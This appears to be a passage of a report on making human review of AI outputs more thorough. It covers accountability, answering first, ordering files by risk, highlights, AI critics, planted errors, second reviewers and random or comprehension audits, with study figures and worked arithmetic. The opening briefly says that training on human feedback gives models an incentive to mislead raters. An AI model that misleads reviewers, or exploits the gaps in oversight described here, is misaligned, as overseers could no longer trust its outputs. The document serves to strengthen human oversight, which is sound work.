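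The objection is weaker for programming. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect, but they didn't repeat the programming experiment or any of the human judgements. They also accept that optimising for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions.

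Llama 3.1 also dates from 2024, so neither result settles how current models respond. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a current model on the same pairs, one with labels from hurried raters and the other with labels from raters who had time to check. New reviewers could then look for errors in both models' answers.

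## What makes people check more thoroughly

Giving raters more time to check improves labels only if they use the extra time. Some remedies make people look at more of the material, and others help them notice more of the errors in what they read. A remedy can also improve one of these while worsening the other.

### Pay and accountability

Money can reduce careless acceptance, but how people earn it seems to matter. A higher bonus for every correct answer reduced overreliance in the maze experiment, while Beck and colleagues' bonus for only the best workers had no clear effect. The tasks also differed in other ways, but paying for each correct answer gives everyone a reason to check. An employer can pay this way only when it already knows the right answers, for instance because it planted the errors.

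Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues as evidence that people check more when they feel accountable for their decisions. In Mosier's 1998 account of pilots in a flight simulator, those who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance made no significant difference. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

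In an experiment by Linda Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick (2000), students using an automated aid made fewer errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. An employer who wants thorough checks should therefore ask reviewers to justify their verdicts. Asking them to explain only why they are behind schedule gives them a reason to approve faster.

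### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to remove the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a similar-tasting replacement that contained less. A simulated AI suggested both choices, and a quarter of the time it suggested removing the wrong ingredient.

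Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The three "cognitive forcing" designs instead made participants give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table gives the results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
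| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs helped people resist the AI's mistakes but hardly changed their overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with these designs were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain. The designs make more sense where accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

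The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. People who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to like and trust the system less, which could make people reluctant to adopt such designs.

Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing designs mostly help people who enjoy mental effort, but their evidence depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, only those people clearly improved at getting both choices right (from 2% to 11%). On the first choice alone, they improved by 21 percentage points and everyone else by 17.

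How much work it takes to answer first depends on the task. A rater can solve a short arithmetic problem before reading two AI solutions, but a reviewer can't write a 20-page report before checking one. Before opening the report, she could list the facts it must get right, though the meal experiment doesn't show whether such a small step would help.

### Putting the riskiest files first

Reviewers with limited time or attention should focus on the most doubtful material. *An Empirical Study on Code Review Activity Prediction* (Olewicki, Habchi and Adams, 2024) tested this with 29 developers at a company. The developers reviewed real code changes of five files each, some with the files in alphabetical order and others with the "hot spots" first. Hot spots were files that had drawn a comment or needed a revision in the company's original review.

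| Measure | Alphabetical order | Hot spots first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 28 | 27 |
| Comments per review | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Share of commented files that were hot spots | 40% | 53% |
| Share of hot spots that drew a comment | 20% | 28% |
| Median review time | 11.4 minutes | 11.4 minutes |

Developers wrote 23% more comments in the same time and targeted them better, but they still left 72% of the hot spots without a comment. The study is small, and the original reviewers may have missed bugs, so files outside the hot spots may also have had bugs.

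The experiment also assumed perfect knowledge of which files were hot spots. Olewicki and colleagues built models to predict them, which scored a median of 40% to 62% on F1, a measure that combines the two shares of hot spots in the table and reaches 100% for perfect predictions. The predictions put more hot spots near the top than alphabetical order did, but the developers never reviewed code in the predicted order. The real benefit is probably smaller than 23% because the predictions are imperfect.

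Ordering files by a bad prediction of where a bug is can be worse than using no prediction. In a hypothetical review of five files, 100% of reviewers read the first file, 90% the second, 80% the third, 70% the fourth and 60% the fifth. If the bug is equally likely to be in any file, an average of 80% of reviewers read the faulty one. If the files instead have a 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% chance of containing the bug, listing them from riskiest to safest raises that average to 88%, while listing them from safest to riskiest lowers it to 72%.

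Bagirov and colleagues sorted files from past reviews by number of changes, which put problematic files closer to the top than alphabetical order did. But sorting old reviews can't show whether people would have caught more bugs.

Changing the order in which people review material can also shift their attention without increasing it. Bouraffa and colleagues describe an experiment by Davide Spadini and colleagues in which 93 developers reviewed code in different orders. Those who read the tests first found more defects in the tests and the same share of defects in the main code. Spadini and colleagues also report that these developers found fewer maintainability problems in the main code.

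Rahman and colleagues suggest that review software also show how much attention each file has had. A reviewer could then see that she had skipped the last three files, and she wouldn't need a prediction of where the bugs are. But software can record only that a file was open, so the display might reassure a team about code that nobody read.

### Fewer and clearer requests

People who answer fewer requests have more attention for each. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder from medical records software with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study was observational, and patients who set off many reminders may differ from others. The result still suggests that cutting routine requests helps. Classifiers that replace approval prompts do this for programming agents.

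In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the user all the changes together. The user is interrupted once instead of many times and can judge how the changes fit together. But the user sees the changes only after the agent has made them, so this approach works better for edits that can be undone than for payments or deletions.

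Clearer requests should help people judge what they are approving, but people can also make safer choices without understanding a request well. Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues (2015) redesigned Chrome's warning about site certificates, and nearly 30% more users chose not to continue to the site. The researchers concluded that they had failed to make the warning well understood, and they credited the increase to its visual design, which promoted the safe choice.

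An approval prompt that makes "refuse" the prominent button might lead users to stop more harmful commands and more harmless ones, because it lowers their threshold for refusing. A prompt that lists the files a command is about to delete would give them better evidence of whether the command is harmful. To tell these two effects apart, researchers would have to count the harmless commands that people refused as well as the harmful ones.

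### Highlighted evidence

Highlighting can speed up a check by showing the reader which facts an answer relies on. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark key facts in a question and wherever they reappeared in the answer. The researchers then asked 63 students to decide whether answers to arithmetic and reading questions were correct. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each. Some students saw the highlights and others saw the same text without them.

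| Measure | No highlights | Highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers that students rejected | 72% | 55% |

With highlights, students took 24% less time but accepted 45% of the wrong answers instead of 28%. By the usual formulas, c rose from about 0.1 to 0.45, so students became more lenient, and d′ fell from about 1.4 to 1.1, so they may also have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Judging from the spread between students, their improvement on correct answers could be due to chance, but their decline on wrong ones probably isn't.

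Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still make users more accurate on real datasets, because language models are right more often than wrong. On these figures, that holds if fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, students would judge 82% of the answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. With highlights, they would accept 45 of the wrong answers instead of 28, so the accuracy gain would come from rejecting fewer correct answers.

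The time saved doesn't help much either. A reviewer who can check half of a large pile of answers without highlights could check 66% of it with them in the same time, but she would catch 36% of the errors in the pile either way.

The highlighted path in the maze experiment worked much better because it visibly passed through a wall when the AI was wrong. The highlights in the student experiment showed which facts an answer mentioned, but an answer can mention every fact and still combine them wrongly. The model that made the mistake also selected the highlights. Linking facts to their source may therefore make a bad answer look well supported.

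### Smaller units, rubrics and AI critics

Dividing work into smaller pieces should leave more attention for each piece. In Rahman and colleagues' data, files in larger code changes were less likely to draw a comment. But very small changes had more bug fixes later than medium-sized ones, perhaps because reviewers lacked context. A reviewer who sees only half of a change can't notice that it contradicts the other half. These are correlations, and a proper test would give reviewers the same change either whole or in parts.

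Rubrics direct attention to particular qualities, but they take time and may not improve people's judgements. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers using a rubric were slower and put the better draft ahead less often, although they also favoured longer drafts less. A rubric with more specific questions might have worked better.

There is stronger evidence for AI critics, which are models that point out possible faults in an output. In a 2022 OpenAI study, William Saunders and colleagues found that people caught about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques. Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, tested critics of AI-written code in 2024. The critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did. Both studies used models that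 are now old, and OpenAI was testing its own critics.

A critic may also make people less watchful for errors it doesn't flag. In the flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues, students with an automatic aid overlooked many of the events that the aid had missed. Suppose a reviewer who catches 70% of errors unaided gets a critic that flags 60% of all errors. She acts on 90% of its correct flags, which catches 54% of all errors. If she still catches 70% of the errors it doesn't flag, her overall catch rate rises to 82%. If she catches only 30% of them, her overall rate falls to 66%, lower than without the critic.

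Having the reviewer record her own findings before she sees the critic's can reduce this risk. But she then has to do a full check herself, so the critic no longer saves her time.

### Planted errors, breaks and rotation

Planting errors in the material people check means they encounter errors more often. Airport security does this with a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Screeners get practice and feedback, and managers can measure the screeners' detection rate.

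Laboratory evidence suggests that retraining can make people more willing to report rare targets, though a simple reminder to be careful probably isn't enough. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2007) tried several methods, and most failed. The successful one was a series of short retraining periods in which targets were common and people learned whether each answer was right. Afterward, people remained more willing to report targets even when targets were rare and they got no feedback. They also raised more false alarms, because the retraining didn't improve their ability to see the targets.

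Planting errors may help reviewers catch only a few more real ones. If a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs with 10 real errors, planting another 50 raises the share with an error from 1% to 6%. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, raising prevalence from 2% to 10% cut the share of missed targets by 12 percentage points. An improvement of that size would let the reviewer catch about one more of the ten real errors. But she would also have to deal with the 50 planted errors, and somebody would have to make sure that none of them reached a user. That extra work is easier to justify when checking drug doses than when checking spelling.

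Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in AI agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is very weak evidence of degraded judgement, though they call it direct evidence. A reviewer who normally catches 70% of planted errors will miss at least five out of ten about 15% of the time by chance. One whose detection rate has dropped to 50% will do so 62% of the time. Managers therefore need dozens of planted errors per person to draw firm conclusions, and the errors have to resemble the AI's real mistakes.

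The case for compulsory breaks is weaker. Studies of airport screeners and English breast screening readers found no clear fall in detection over longer sessions. Neither result covers people watching an agent's actions continuously for hours, where breaks are more likely to help.

Rotation moves people between tasks, or between work with AI and work without it. Changing tasks could restore attention if boredom is the problem, and working without AI could preserve the skills a reviewer needs to recognise mistakes. But each change of task takes time because the reviewer has to relearn the context. Sending fewer cases to a tired reviewer may be simpler if software can identify the cases that matter.

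### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 9% and catch 91%. They catch less than that if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

In the second row of this invented example, a fifth of the errors can be caught only with knowledge that none of the reviewers has. Each reviewer catches 87.5% of the other errors, so the individual catch rate is again 70%.

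| Type of misses | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| A fifth of errors invisible to all | 70% | 79% | 80% |

In the second case, a third reviewer adds almost nothing, but a weaker reviewer with different knowledge would add more. For example, if she catches only 60% of errors but does equally well on both kinds, she and one of the original reviewers would catch 88% together.

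Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a flight simulation were just as likely as people working alone to overlook events that the automatic aid had missed and to follow its wrong advice. Both crew members had the same aid and the same reason to rely on it. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers similarly blocked fewer of the dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed than they would have if their misses were unrelated to the classifier's.

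The same problem arises when an AI checks another AI's work. A second copy of the same model may accept the same false claim for the same reason. A different model could help, but models trained on similar material can share mistakes too. Before relying on a second reviewer, a team should measure how many of the first reviewer's missed errors it catches, because two reviewers with high catch rates can still miss the same errors.

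Adding a second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of review. Mitchell and colleagues suggest an additional human review for consequential actions, which limits the added cost to cases where a missed error would do the most harm. Each reviewer may still check less carefully because she knows about the other. Having them record their verdicts separately at least prevents the second from copying the first.

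### What a random audit can find

A random audit is a careful check of some outputs, which an auditor selects by chance. If a share e of the outputs contain errors and the auditor detects a share d of the errors she sees, the chance of finding at least one among n outputs is

P(at least one found) = 1 − (1 − e × d)ⁿ

If 1% of outputs contain errors and an auditor detects 70% of those errors, her chance of catching at least one in 300 outputs is 1 − 0.993³⁰⁰, or 88%. She would have to audit 427 outputs to raise that chance to 95%. The chance depends heavily on how common errors are.

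| Share of outputs with an error | Chance of finding at least one in 300 |
|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 19% |

An audit like this can reveal a problem, but it removes very few of the errors. A batch of 10,000 outputs with a 1% error rate has 100 errors. The auditor would find about two of them in her sample of 300, and about 98 would remain after she corrected those. The audit is useful if it leads to further action, such as checking the whole batch or repairing the system that produced it.

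A batch can contain errors even when an audit finds none. If an auditor detects 70% of errors and finds none in 300 outputs, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.4%, at 95% confidence. If she overestimates her detection rate, the true limit is higher.

Auditors can find more errors by choosing suspicious outputs to check, but the error rate in that selection can't be treated as the rate in the whole batch. Checking both a random sample to estimate how common errors are and a targeted sample to find as many as possible works better.

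### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues propose random and targeted audits of people's understanding. Their "comprehension audits" are meant for companies that use AI to develop more advanced AI. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new training method, and studies it before telling the team. The team then has to explain it at short notice, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, without using AI to produce the answers.

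The team must understand the design, how the software behaves and why they made their main decisions. They need a good grasp of the results, but they don't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field knows. Only one person on the team needs to be able to answer each important question. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until they fix the problem. The team can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for a failure.

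The proposal uses the same arithmetic as an audit of outputs. If teams would fail on 25% of their work, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail on 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure. If she recognises only 70% of them, she needs 24 and 130 audits instead.

Audits could also change how people work between audits. If a company audits one piece of work in 50, and failing an audit delays a release by 100 hours, a team that doesn't understand its work faces an expected delay of two hours per piece. The team therefore has a reason to spend up to two hours on each piece learning what its agents produced, in line with the cost-benefit rule for checking.

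However, people can understand work and still miss its errors. A developer might explain a customer discount perfectly but overlook that the code leaves out one membership level. Teams might also rehearse their answers, and auditors whose income depends on the company might be reluctant to fail anyone. Short notice, follow-up questions and outside oversight of the auditors are meant to limit these problems.

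The arithmetic is sound and there is some evidence for accountability, but comprehension audits have no track record. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and say their grading rules need refinement. They suggest a pilot at a leading AI company in which failures wouldn't restrict development. The pilot could show whether auditors agree on grades, but not whether the threat of a paused release makes teams read more carefully.

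### Combining remedies

Mitchell and colleagues argue that no single measure will be enough. Besides planted errors, rotation and second reviews, they recommend training, separating reviewers from people who benefit from approval, and removing targets that reward volume. Their paper includes no trial of these measures, alone or together. The experiments on forcing designs, accountability and retraining support some of them, but mostly in tasks much simpler than supervising an agent.

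They also propose monitoring reviewers for signs of fading attention, such as falling review times with a constant approval rate. These signs can be misleading. The breast screening readers, for example, sped up over a session without a measurable loss of cancer detection. Two newer suggestions are to track whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes easier to skim as its user tires. Mitchell and colleagues recognise that all this is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that short review times trigger a warning can leave the page open without reading it.

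Combining several remedies also makes checking more work, which gives people a reason to avoid it. Many Claude Code users already set standing permissions to avoid prompts, and more would probably do so if they had to justify every approval in writing.
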